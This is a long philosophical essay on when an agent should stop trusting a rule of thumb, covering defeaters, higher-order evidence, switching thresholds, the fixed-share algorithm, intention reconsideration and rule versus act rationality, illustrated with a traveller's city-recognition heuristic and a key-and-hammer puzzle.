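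Some reliabilists avoid Goldman's condition by describing the original process more narrowly. *Defeaters and the generality problem* (2021) treats defeat as a special case of the problem of choosing how broadly to describe a process. If the traveller's process is "following recognition despite a credible warning", and nearly all such warnings are true, then the process is unreliable and no extra condition is needed. Beddor objects that people don't ordinarily classify processes this way. He also points out that evidence someone ignores may have no effect on her belief, so it is odd to include it in a description of what caused the belief.

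Beddor tentatively suggests a simpler account, on which a belief is defeated if and only if the believer has sufficiently good reason to abandon it. This gives the right results for Harry and Clarence, and apparently for Jane. But "good reason" is an epistemic term, and reliabilists hoped to explain such terms rather than assume them. This is a serious problem for a theory that tries to reduce justification to success rates. It matters much less for deciding what the traveller should do, because she can use the idea of a good reason without a theory of it.

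### Sceptics about defeat

*Reliabilism and Defeat* reports that epistemologists have usually responded to the problem defeat poses for reliabilism by rejecting or seriously modifying reliabilism, or by concluding that defeat is impossible or rarer than most people assume. Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, explores the second response. In her example, Suzy sees a red object in normal light and knows that it is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, falsely, that the object is under red lighting that would make it look red whatever its colour. Suzy ignores this and keeps her belief. Most epistemologists think she no longer knows that the object is red, and Lasonen Aarnio asks what could have taken Suzy's knowledge away.

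On one simple externalist theory, knowledge is belief that could not easily have been false. The authority's remark changed neither the lighting nor Suzy's eyesight. She still holds her belief on the same basis, and nothing could easily have led her to think the object was another colour. So if her belief was safe from error before the remark, it still is. Lasonen Aarnio concludes that Suzy may still know the object is red.

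She nevertheless thinks that Suzy is unreasonable, because a good method is not always a good method to adopt. Consider the method of believing what one sees even when there is evidence against trusting one's senses. Anyone who follows it successfully gets a true belief, since nobody can see that an object is red unless it is red. But people who adopt this method will also keep their belief when they only seem to see that an object is red, including when their senses really are untrustworthy. They would do better overall to suspend judgement when they have such evidence.

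Baker-Hytch and Benton give a different explanation of what is wrong with Suzy's conduct. They start from the norm that one should believe something only if one knows it. Anyone trying to follow this norm should drop a belief once she accepts that it isn't knowledge. Someone who keeps the belief anyway is like a driver who goes through a green light that he thinks is red. He hasn't broken the traffic rule, but a person trying to obey it wouldn't have driven through.

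This explanation doesn't cover the most stubborn people, as Baker-Hytch and Benton acknowledge. If Suzy dismisses the warning as irrelevant, she never comes to think that she lacks knowledge, so she doesn't violate the second norm. Lasonen Aarnio can still criticise Suzy for her habit of ignoring warnings, because that criticism doesn't depend on what Suzy thinks about her own knowledge.

Baker-Hytch and Benton also argue that defeat can't simply be a loss of probability. Suppose you know that the widgets on a conveyor belt are red, and then someone tells you that red lights are shining on them. If everything you know is part of your evidence, the probability that the widgets are red, given your evidence, is 1, and the report can't reduce it. If your evidence includes only how things appear, the report can reduce the probability. But the hypothesis that the widgets are not red but look red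 also predicts their appearance with certainty, so their looking red supports "they are red" no better than it supports this illusion. Baker-Hytch and Benton therefore doubt that the appearance could have given you knowledge in the first place.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, because a hypothesis can predict the evidence perfectly and still be very unlikely. Suppose that half of all widgets are red, that 99% of red widgets look red, and that 1% of all widgets look red but are not. Then about 98% of the widgets that look red are red. Baker-Hytch and Benton accept that the probability can be this high, so their objection depends on a demanding view of knowledge.

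Neither half does much to protect the recognition rule from defeat. The first doesn't apply because a rule that is wrong 20 times in 100 hardly gives the traveller knowledge. The second doesn't apply because her evidence is that she recognises one name, and the warning lowers the probability of her answer. Even sceptics about defeat usually find fault with a person who ignores such a warning. Simion, in *Defeat*, puts knowledge at the centre of epistemology and still accepts defeat, treating defeaters as indicators of ignorance.

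### Three views of misleading warnings

A warning about one's own reasoning or method is higher-order evidence, whereas first-order evidence bears directly on the question. When the traveller compares two cities, her recognising one of them is first-order evidence about which is larger, and her friend's report is higher-order evidence about how far to trust that recognition. If she believes her answer while believing that she isn't justified in holding it, philosophers call her state epistemic akrasia.

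Many philosophers think that epistemic akrasia is always irrational. Agolli (2026) points out in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that this view doesn't settle which of the two beliefs to give up. The traveller could avoid akrasia by dropping either her answer or her doubt about it. Agolli describes three views about a person who reasoned well and then received a credible but misleading warning.

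On defeat views, the warning removes her justification for her original belief, so she should give up that belief. Pollock treats the red lights this way. A person who follows this advice will sometimes abandon a belief that she reached correctly.

Titelbaum defends the right-reason view, which holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. On this view, someone whose original reasoning was correct should keep the belief and give up any doubt about the reasoning.

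On level-splitting views, someone warned that their reasoning is unreliable may be justified both in keeping their original conclusion and in believing that it is unjustified. The first-order evidence still supports the conclusion, while the warning supports the second belief. That second belief would then be mistaken, but a rational person could hold both.

The last two views are more plausible for some kinds of reasoning than for others. Suppose the traveller adds up a restaurant bill correctly and her friend wrongly tells her that she is too tired to add. The prices on the bill entail the total whatever her friend says, so in some sense she has excellent grounds for her answer. Recognising a city, by contrast, supports the conclusion that it is larger only if better-known cities on the list tend to be larger, which the friend's warning gives her reason to doubt.

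If justification depends on the traveller's evidence, defeat views fit heuristics best, because her friend's warning leaves her with almost no support for her answer. An externalist can still favour level-splitting and say that the rule's actual success on an ordinary list justifies her answer, while the warning justifies her doubt. But this wouldn't help her decide what to think.

### Using a rule to dismiss a warning about it

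Defeat theorists also argue that if akrasia were permissible, people could dismiss any warning about their reliability. Suppose the traveller still believes that the city she recognises is larger, but accepts that her evidence doesn't support this. She can then conclude that her evidence happens to be misleading in this case. Agolli, citing Elga and Horowitz, calls this pattern of reasoning bootstrapping. She would be rejecting the warning by relying on the conclusion it challenges.

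Suppose she uses the recognition rule on 20 pairs from the disaster list and then wonders whether her friend was right. To check her answers, she asks again which city in each pair is larger. If she uses recognition again, she will find that she got all 20 right and conclude that the rule works perfectly on this list, when in fact she would have got about nine right. She would get a perfect score on any list this way, so her score is no evidence of how well the rule works on this one. If she had looked up the populations in an atlas, she could have found her errors.

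David Christensen's principle of Independence forbids this kind of reasoning. As Agolli states it, when you assess a challenge to one of your beliefs, you may not rely on the reasoning behind that belief. The traveller must therefore set aside her recognition-based answers while she decides whether to trust the warning. She can still consider whether her friend is usually right, whether he might have confused two lists and whether she remembers disasters in the places named. If these considerations show that the warning is mistaken, Independence allows her to dismiss it and go back to her rule.

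An agent can easily apply the principle when a warning concerns a single rule, because it has other ways of checking. A warning that its memory, senses and reasoning are all defective is much harder to deal with, because if the agent sets them all aside, it has nothing left with which to assess the warning. Pollock makes a related point about artificial agents, which must use built-in inference schemes to learn anything about how reliable other inferences are. An agent can test its methods against one another, but it can't test them all without relying on any of them.

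Defenders of level-splitting can reject bootstrapping, but they have to explain what is wrong with it if the two beliefs it combines can both be justified. Lasonen Aarnio answers by appealing to the habits of thought people are capable of.

### Suspending belief and having to act

After a credible warning, the traveller can stop believing her answers and have no opinion about which city is larger. She can't avoid acting in the same way, because if she has to answer a question, leaving it blank is also a choice with consequences. An agent often can't wait until its doubts are settled, either. Pollock notes that reasoning never finishes, so an agent that has to act must use the best solutions it has found by then.

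Agolli gives a scoring scheme for an agent that can report a conclusion, withhold it or check it first. Reporting a good conclusion earns one unit and reporting a bad one loses one. Withholding scores zero. Checking costs 0.2 units and reveals whether the conclusion is good, so that the agent reports only good ones. If we apply this scheme to the traveller's answers and count correct answers as good, her average scores are as follows:

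| Option | Ordinary list (80% correct) | Disaster list (45% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Report without checking | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Check first | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

She does equally well on an ordinary list whether or not she checks, but on the disaster list checking is clearly best, and withholding an answer is better than reporting it unchecked. A warning can therefore be a good reason to check a conclusion, as well as a reason to stop believing it.

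These results depend on a blank answer scoring zero. Suppose instead that nobody can check the answers and that a blank scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. On the disaster list, the recognition rule still averages −0.10, which is better than leaving every question blank. Tossing a coin would average 0 and picking the unfamiliar city would average 0.10, so the traveller should use one of those methods if she can. If she can only choose between the rule and a blank, she should write down the rule's answer, even though she has good reason not to believe it.

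## How much evidence should make an agent switch

On the disaster list, the recognition rule does better than leaving an answer blank when blanks count as mistakes, but worse than tossing a coin. The traveller therefore has to compare the rule with her alternatives, because she can't decide whether to use it just from knowing that it is unreliable.

Beating chance is no reason to use the recognition heuristic when a better method is available. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz makes this point in *Cognitive success* (2014). He adds that people can learn the heuristic's success rate in an environment only in retrospect, so a standard based on that rate is little help to someone who has to choose now.

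An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can still compare methods by working out how often each should succeed on average. Suppose the traveller has heard a vague warning and gives a probability p to having a disaster list. She can expect the recognition rule to be right with a probability of

0.80 × (1 − p) + 0.45 × p.

Suppose also that her general knowledge of geography would give her the right answer 60% of the time on either kind of list. The two methods are equally good when p is about 0.57. Below that figure she should use recognition, and above it she should use geography. This is her switching threshold, the probability of a changed environment above which the alternative has the higher expected payoff. It depends on two quantities:

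threshold = cost / (cost + gain)

The loss is the accuracy she gives up by switching if the list is ordinary, here 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and the gain is the accuracy she adds by switching if it is a disaster list, here 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. If her only alternative is to flip a coin, the loss rises to 0.30, the gain falls to 0.05 and the threshold rises to 0.86. A 70% chance of a disaster list would therefore be a good reason to switch to geography but not to a coin. If the alternative does no better than the rule even on a disaster list, she has nothing to gain by switching, whatever the evidence about the list.

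The formula assumes she cares only about her average score. At p = 0.5, recognition scores slightly higher on average, 62.5% against 60%. But if she needs half marks to pass a test, geography is safer, because she will probably fail with recognition if the list is bad. Wallin and Gärdenfors (2000) observe in *Smart people who make simple heuristics work* that an agent who knows she lacks relevant knowledge may choose a less risky heuristic. Such an agent in effect has a lower threshold for switching.

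### Counting failures

Often the only sign that a rule has become unreliable is that it starts to fail, and one failure proves little because good rules fail too. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a puzzle they devised, in which the right response to such failures has an exact answer. A locked chest blocks the agent's way, with a key and a hammer beside it. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. Whenever a tool fails, the agent observes only that nothing happened.

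Let v be the share of chests that have changed. If a chest has changed, the key is certain to fail however often the agent tries it. If the chest is normal, the key fails each time with a probability of 0.2, so it fails k times in a row with a probability of 0.2^k. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the chest has changed after k failures:

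π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

The top line is the probability that the chest has changed and the key has failed k times. The bottom line adds the probability that the chest is normal and the key has failed k times by bad luck. If 5% of chests have changed, the results are:

- after one failure, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%
- after two failures, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 57%
- after three failures, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008) ≈ 87%

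Now suppose the agent has one attempt left. The key will work only if the chest is normal and the agent is lucky, which has a probability of 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer will work if the chest has changed, which has a probability of π. The hammer is the better choice when

π > 0.8 × (1 − π), that is, when π > 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44.

The threshold formula applies here too, with a cost of 0.8 and a gain of 1. After the key fails once, it still has a 63% chance of opening the chest, compared with 21% for the hammer. After it fails twice, its chance drops to 35% and the hammer's rises to 57%, so the agent should try the key twice before switching to the hammer.

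The threshold stays the same if the agent has plenty of attempts and wants to open the chest as soon as possible. If both tools fail, the agent will have learned the same things in either order, so it should start with the tool more likely to work now.

The right moment to switch depends on how well the hammer works. If the hammer opened only half of the changed chests, the threshold would rise to 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62, and the agent should wait for a third failure. If there were no hammer, the agent should keep turning the key, which still has an 11% chance of working after three failures.

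The number of failures that should make the agent switch also depends on the key's record. A long record of stability is a reason to persist. If 30% of chests have changed, a single failure raises the probability of a change to 68% and the agent should switch at once, but if only 1% have, it should wait for three failures. A record of opening nearly all normal chests is a reason to switch sooner. Suppose the key opens 99% of them, with 5% of all chests changed as before. One failure then raises the probability of a change from 5% to 84%, because the key rarely fails on normal chests, and the agent should switch immediately. If the key opens only half of the normal chests, the agent should wait for four failures. An agent that remembers only that its rule "has usually worked" can't tell which of these cases it is in.

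Failures of the recognition rule are much weaker evidence than failures of the key, because the rule is often wrong on ordinary lists and often right on disaster lists. Suppose the traveller starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that she has a disaster list, and someone tells her the right answers as she goes along. If she gets 5 of the first 10 wrong, that probability rises only to about 32%, and she should keep using recognition. If she gets 10 of the first 20 wrong, it rises to about 81%, and she should switch to geography.

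### Paying to find out

An agent can also investigate before choosing. Suppose an agent with one attempt left can inspect the lock, and the inspection shows for certain whether the chest has changed. The agent can then choose the right tool, so its chance of success is π + 0.8 × (1 − π). The table compares this with the chance of success for each tool when 5% of chests have changed. The last column gives the most the agent should pay for the inspection, as a share of the prize.

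| Failures so far | Chest has changed | Key works | Hammer works | Success after inspection | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% | 81% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% | 84% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% | 91% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% | 97% | 0.11 |

If inspecting the lock lowers the payoff by 0.15, the agent should inspect it after seeing one or two failures, but not after seeing none or three. Inspection is most useful when the two tools are about equally likely to work. After three failures, the agent has even more reason to distrust the key, but inspection is of little use because the hammer will almost certainly work.

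Careful reasoning can also be wrong. Suppose the inspection gives the right verdict only 90% of the time. It is still worth up to 0.25 after two failures, but less than 0.01 after three. Before any failure it is worth nothing, and an agent that always obeyed the verdict would open the chest 73% of the time, compared with 76% if it just turned the key. Changed chests are so rare at that stage that most alarms would be false. An agent shouldn't assume that a slower method will improve on its rule of thumb just because the slower method is usually right.

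### Selecting methods by past success

The puzzle is easy to solve partly because the agent knows how often chests change, what a changed chest is like and which tool will open it. According to Schurz, an agent often can't see the features of its environment that determine whether a method succeeds, and often can't recognise or foresee changes in them. In such cases, the agent has to learn from results which of its methods is working.

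Schurz argues that the ideal guide for an agent, a complete list of instructions of the form "in this kind of environment, use this method", cannot exist. An agent that followed such a list would have a single strategy that was best in every environment, and results in formal learning theory rule out a strategy that beats all possible methods everywhere. He therefore proposes a more modest aim, which is to do at least as well in the long run as the best of the methods the agent actually has. He and Paul Thorn call this access-optimality.

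An agent can decide when to switch by copying whichever method has the best record so far. This usually works, but Schurz notes that it fails when the methods' success rates keep oscillating. Suppose method A is right only in even rounds, method B is right only in odd rounds, and the agent uses A when their records are level. In round 1 the agent uses A, which is wrong. B then has the better record, so the agent uses B in round 2, which is also wrong. The records are level again and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds, each method has been right 50 times and the agent has never been right.

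Thorn and Schurz's *Attractivity Weighting* describes a procedure that avoids this problem by averaging the predictions of the most successful methods, giving each method a weight that depends on how much better it has done than the procedure itself. Often one method is so far ahead that the procedure follows it alone. In the oscillating case, an agent that gave A and B equal weight would be half wrong in every round, which is no worse than relying on either one. Thorn and Schurz say the procedure is guaranteed to do at least as well in the long run as the best single method available to it.

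In the short run, the procedure may do slightly worse than the best method, and Schurz says this loss disappears only when the number of rounds is large compared with the number of methods. Other ways of selecting methods beat it in particular environments. He suggests adding any such rival to the methods the procedure chooses from, which keeps the long-run guarantee. This is sensible for an agent with thousands of similar decisions ahead, but it offers much less to someone making a single decision.

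### Fixed share

Matching the best single method isn't enough if different methods are best at different times. The traveller who moves between ordinary and disaster lists wants to do as well as someone who used recognition on the ordinary lists and geography on the disaster lists. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) gives algorithms for this problem, and the best known is fixed share.

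The algorithm keeps one weight for each of the agent's n methods, and the agent gives more influence to methods with larger weights. After every round it changes the weights in two steps. In the first, it reduces each method's weight according to the method's loss in that round, meaning the size of its error:

u_i = w_i × e^(−η × loss_i)

Here w_i is the old weight of method i, and η controls how severely errors reduce it. In the second step, each method gives up a small fraction α of its weight, which the other methods share equally:

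new w_i = (1 − α) × u_i + (α / (n − 1)) × (the sum of u_j over all the other methods j)

The second step keeps any method from losing so much weight that it can't recover. Suppose each error halves a method's weight. For 1,000 rounds method A is always right and method B always wrong, and after that A is always wrong and B always right. Without the sharing step, B's weight has halved 1,000 times by then, and A keeps the larger weight for roughly another 1,000 rounds. With the sharing step and α = 0.01, B never falls below about 2% of the total weight, and it overtakes A six rounds after the change, even if A had been right for a million rounds.

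This readiness to switch makes the agent perform worse while nothing is changing, because it always gives some influence to methods that are doing badly. With α = 0.1, B would overtake A after only two rounds, but B would also have held about 18% of the weight during the long stable period, despite always being wrong. The best α depends on how often the environment changes, which the agent may not know. In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet proposes a way to tune α automatically, though it adds some loss and uses more memory.

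Herbster and Warmuth prove a guarantee about the total loss. They compare the algorithm with an ideal rival who looks back over all the rounds, divides them into stretches and picks the best method for each stretch. If the rival changes methods s times and has a total loss of L, and no single round can cost more than one unit, then the algorithm's additional loss is at most of the order of

s log n + s log(L / s).

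This doesn't grow directly with the number of rounds, and it grows only slowly with the number of methods. It holds without any assumption about why or when the environment changes, whereas the calculation for the chest required a value for v.

The guarantee only compares the algorithm with the agent's own methods, so if they are all bad, the algorithm will do about as badly as the best sequence of them. The guarantee is also of little use when changes are very frequent, because the permitted extra loss can then be as large as the loss from being wrong every time. Because it limits only the total loss, it allows a run of errors just after a change, which could be disastrous if one of them is irreversible. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) study a more demanding goal called adaptive regret, which compares an algorithm with the best method over shorter intervals as well as over the whole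 sequence, but even this doesn't prevent a fatal first mistake.

Old environments often come back. The traveller who finishes with a disaster list will probably see ordinary lists again, and she shouldn't have to relearn the value of recognition when she does. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (2001) deals with cases like hers, in which the best method keeps shifting back and forth within a small group. Its solution mixes in weights from earlier rounds, so that a method that once did well can regain weight quickly. An agent with this kind of memory can stop using a rule in one place without losing what it knows about the rule's success elsewhere.

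### How often to reconsider

Updating a few weights after every round takes little effort, but reconsidering what to do may take a lot. An agent must reconsider often enough to catch important changes, but if it does so constantly, it gets nothing done. *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents* (Cariani, 2024) reviews attempts to find a balance, many of them tested in a simulated world called Tileworld. In Pollack and Ringuette's original version, an agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear as it works, so it must repeatedly decide whether to keep heading for the hole it has chosen.

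In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff compared several kinds of agent in a variant of this world. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering. A cautious agent reconsiders at every clock tick, and others reconsider after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

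A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a check costs c, that the environment changes with a small probability q in each round, and that an unnoticed change costs d per round. If the agent checks every m rounds, a change goes unnoticed for about m/2 rounds on average, so the cost per round is about

c/m + q × d × m/2,

which is lowest when m = √(2c / (q × d)). For example, let a check cost the traveller 0.2 of a correct answer, and let an unnoticed change cost her 0.15 per pair, the difference between geography and recognition on a disaster list. If her source changes about once in 100 pairs, she should check about every 16 pairs. If it changes once in 10,000, she should check about every 160. Her checks should become rarer as the environment becomes more stable, but not in proportion, because a change that does happen would otherwise go unnoticed for too long.

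An agent that checks on a schedule ignores what happens between checks. If it is heading for a hole worth 7 points, it needn't stop to deliberate when one worth 2 appears, but perhaps it should when one worth 9 does. Cariani starts from a design for artificial agents that Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published in 1988. Their agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless a separate process, the filter override, brings one of them to its attention. This process must take less computation than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. The override therefore shouldn't compare the overall value of every option with that of the plan, which takes almost as much work as deciding what to do.

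Cariani proposes that the agent compare options on single features that it can observe at little or no cost, such as the points for a hole or its distance. It should reconsider its plan if, for some such feature i,

d_i(alternative) − d_i(current plan) > τ_i,

where d_i is the value of an option on feature i and τ_i is the threshold for that feature. Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole when a 7-point hole appears. With a threshold of 1 point it will think again, and with a threshold of 3 it won't. If it does think again, it may still decide to go on to the 5-point hole because the new one is too far away. Reconsidering is only the decision to look.

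The same idea can apply to an agent that has settled on a rule of thumb. The traveller could keep a running count of how many recent pairs she got right using recognition and how many she would have got right using geography, and stop to think only when geography is ahead by some margin. This margin can be smaller than the one she would need to change methods, because stopping to think does less harm than switching wrongly.

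Cariani accepts that features the agent can't easily observe will never trigger reconsideration, which he regards as part of what keeps plans stable. This is a serious gap when a rule is failing. If nobody tells the traveller the right answers and the names look ordinary, nothing she can easily observe will prompt her to reconsider. An occasional scheduled check would help her, so it seems sensible to combine the two approaches. Cariani thinks approaches like his will do better than purely scheduled checks, but he doesn't test his principle and says it needs to be compared with its rivals in simulations.

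### When a rule hides its own failure

All these methods depend on results that would look different if the rule were failing, but sometimes the agent's own actions prevent it from getting such results. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent who acts on her beliefs about what causes what, observes the outcome and revises her beliefs. She reaches a steady state when her beliefs can explain the results of the action they lead her to take. She then has no reason to revise them, so she repeats the action. The beliefs may be false, and may stay false however many times she repeats it.

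One example is an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun wouldn't rise without it. They have never missed a day, and the sun has always risen, as they predicted. That record can't show whether the ritual makes any difference, because it includes no mornings without the ritual. Missing a day would settle the question, but they would be very reluctant to try it because they believe it would be catastrophic.

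Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. The scheme worked until people began breeding cobras to collect the money. Many of these snakes escaped, and the number of cobras rose sharply. The governor could see the increase, and his original beliefs couldn't explain it, so he learned that he had made a mistake. Had he looked only at how many dead cobras people brought in, he would have thought the scheme was increasingly successful, because breeding raised that number too.

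An agent can also miss a rule of thumb's failures for more ordinary reasons. Suppose a recruiter rejects every applicant without a degree. She sees how the graduates she hires turn out, but not how the people she rejected would have done. Her rule may have an excellent record and still be worse than an alternative she has never tried. The traveller doesn't have this problem if she gets the right answers afterwards, because she can work out how any method would have scored on the same pairs. Fixed share and attractivity weighting both rely on knowing how the methods the agent didn't use would have performed.

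The recruiter can get the information by sometimes acting against her rule, such as by hiring a few promising applicants without degrees. Each trial has a downside, so it is worth making only if what she learns could change enough later decisions. But no amount of evidence will help an agent that has ruled out change in advance. If v is 0 in the chest puzzle, π(k) is 0 for every k. The chance of ten failures in a row with a normal chest is only about one in ten million, yet an agent certain that chests never change would blame bad luck and turn the key again. An agent can notice that its environment has changed only if it gave that possibility some probability from the start, however small.

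### Finding a replacement

An agent can know that a rule has failed without knowing what to use instead. The traveller already had geography as an alternative, and the agent with the chest already had a hammer. If none of an agent's methods works in its new environment, it needs new ones, which may be very hard to find.

Gigerenzer and other supporters of ecological rationality describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a set of heuristics and a way of choosing among them. Each heuristic is easy to use, but Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* that adapting such a toolbox to an environment may still require an impossible amount of computation.

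In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) formalise the problem of finding a toolbox of heuristics that selects satisfactory actions often enough in a given environment. They represent each heuristic as an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action, with a default action at the end. The agent takes the action paired with the first cue that holds, or the default if none does. A similar list selects the heuristic. The traveller's might be "if the names come from disaster reports, use geography; if I recognise exactly one city, use recognition; otherwise, guess".

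Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, so any process guaranteed to solve it would need astronomical resources as environments grow. This applies to evolution, learning and any mixture of them. Several plausible assumptions don't make the problem easier, including that the toolbox evolved along with its environment. The result means that an appeal to adaptation can't yet explain how people came to have an adaptive toolbox, though Rich and colleagues stress that it doesn't show people lack one.

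The proof also limits what fixed share can do. An agent can't avoid the search by giving a weight to every possible heuristic and letting the results decide, because the algorithm has to update every weight in every round, and even 20 cues can be checked in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. The extra loss from having so many candidates would be modest, since the number of methods appears only as a logarithm in Herbster and Warmuth's guarantee, here about 42. The proof gives strong reason to think that there is no general shortcut for finding a good toolbox. Sorting has one, which is why anyone can sort a pack of cards even though it has far more possible orders.

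These results concern guarantees for environments in general, so a particular agent may be luckier. The traveller, for example, needs to add only one line at the top of her list to handle disaster reports. A small repair like this can be easy to find when the agent knows why its rule is failing. Wallin and Gärdenfors suggest that people do form hypotheses about the causes behind their cues, and that these hypotheses may explain their decisions better than correlations alone. An agent that knows only that its rule has begun to fail has much less to guide its search. If it has to act before it finds a better rule, it should use the best method it already has, which may still be the failing rule.

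## Justifying the rule or justifying the single act

The method that is best for one decision may not be the best one to have as a habit. This gives a defender of heuristics an argument for carrying on with a rule even in a case where it does badly:

1. A limited agent should follow the rule that does best on the whole, across all the cases in which it would use that rule.
2. An act is rational if it comes from such a rule.
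3. So the act is rational even in a case where the rule does badly.

Moral philosophers have long argued about this kind of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should design rules for the good of mankind but always act by the rules themselves. The economist Robert Aumann applied the same idea to self-interest.

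### Aumann's distinction

Aumann's *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality* contrasts two ways of maximising. An act-rational agent chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational agent chooses, for each kind of situation, a rule that is usually best or best on the whole. Aumann had already used both terms in *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995).

Aumann's main example is the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide 100 German marks, and a responder in another room accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The two don't know each other and play only once. In the experiments Aumann describes, most offers gave the responder 35 marks or more, and responders accepted them. They usually rejected offers of 20 marks, although 20 marks is better than nothing.

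In a lecture to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann explains these refusals by the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach". In ordinary life, someone who accepts insulting offers gets a reputation as an easy target. People follow the rule out of pride and anger, without working out how it protects their reputation, and they feel the same way even when nobody will ever hear what they did.

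An invented example shows how such a rule could be best overall. Suppose a responder gets 100 offers a year, 95 from people who know her reputation and 5 from strangers she will never meet again. Strangers always offer 20 marks. The others offer 35 if she has a reputation for refusing low offers, and 20 if she doesn't.

| Rule | Income in a year |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2,000 marks |
| Refuse all low offers | 3,325 marks |
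| Refuse low offers except from strangers | 3,425 marks |

Refusing all low offers is much better than accepting everything, but making an exception for strangers is better still. An agent who keeps adding exceptions wherever they improve her results will end up doing whatever an act-rational agent would do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists a similar collapse among the main objections to rule utilitarianism, the view that we should judge moral rules by their effects on everyone's welfare.

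Recognizing exceptions takes effort, though, and this can prevent the collapse. If it costs the responder more than one mark per offer to find out whether she is dealing with a stranger, she should refuse all low offers. Aumann says he fastens his seat belt even when driving slowly around the block, because he could make the trip three times before deciding whether it was long enough to need one.

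Aumann presents rule-rationality as a description of how people and animals behave, and says it has no normative implications. He doesn't claim that an act is rational because it comes from the best rule. He considers it foolish to follow a rule against one's interests, except when thinking is too much trouble. He would advise the responder to take the 20 marks, though he admits he might not do so himself.

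### Rational methods and irrational acts

The claim that acts inherit their rationality from rules therefore needs a separate defence. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) examines this claim through what he calls the problem of rational irrationality. A traveller might book the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This method, called satisficing, saves time and usually finds a decent room, but it also makes her reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for nearly $150.

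She had more reason to book the room she rejected, yet she used a sensible method correctly. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when thinking is not worth the effort. Thorstad compares three ways to avoid this paradox.

The first option is to weaken the standard for acts. According to Michael Slote's satisficing consequentialism, an act is right if its results are good enough, so booking the barely acceptable room is not wrong. Thorstad objects that this would also allow someone selling her house to turn down a higher price that involved no extra delay or risk. He adds that people who learn they booked the wrong room or borrowed too much usually take back their decision. If rationality required only good enough results, they would have no reason to do so.

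The second way, which Thorstad calls indirection, is to count an act as rational if the deliberation behind it was rational. Most theorists of bounded rationality take this view, following Herbert Simon, who called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. This view supports the argument for continuing to use a rule, because a bad booking counts as rational if satisficing was a rational method.

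Thorstad tests indirection on a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad cites evidence that they are somewhat aware that they might be wrong. They could check, but checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so even a good policy about when to check will let some errors through. If their policy was rational, indirection implies that their belief about the ball is rational too. Thorstad finds this implausible and would rather say that only the policy is rational.

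His own solution is to assess the booking and the method separately. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected value, and a method is rational if no other method has a higher expected value once we count the effort each takes. Because effort counts only against the method, a rational method can lead to an irrational booking. This removes the paradox because no single act is both rational and irrational.

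Thorstad adds that we should usually care at least as much about the method as about the act. He imagines a mother whose urgent problems take up all her attention. She borrows too much and her family loses its home. He thinks she divided her attention rationally, and that this can matter for whether it is fair to leave the family homeless. But he thinks the loan itself was irrational, because her family can blame her for it. That inference is open to doubt, since her family might be angry about the loan while accepting that she did as well as anyone could.

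Separate assessment also helps address a regress problem. An agent that must choose a method before it acts seems to need a method for choosing methods, then another to choose that one, and so on. Thorstad replies that an agent faces a decision only where it has real options, and on many views it has them only at the first few levels, so it can act without solving the whole series.

If Thorstad is right, a good rule can't make a bad act rational. But he judges acts and methods by what the agent could expect beforehand, so an act can be rational even if it turns out badly. The traveller who has a disaster list and no warning makes no mistake in her method or her act, because choosing the city she recognises gives her the best chance of being right on her evidence. A rational method leads to an irrational act only when the agent has information that favours a different act and the method ignores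 it.

Evidence that a rule is failing is information of this kind. It also weakens the case for using the rule, because a rule saves the effort of thinking only if one hasn't already done the thinking. Once the conference visitor has noticed that the $100 room is better, she saves no effort by ignoring that fact.

### Rule worship

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, makes a similar objection to utilitarians who judge rules, rather than acts, by their results. He accepts that people need rules of thumb when they have no time to calculate. But suppose someone has calculated the results, trusts her calculation and knows that breaking the rule would do more good. Smart argues that keeping the rule anyway would be superstitious rule worship.

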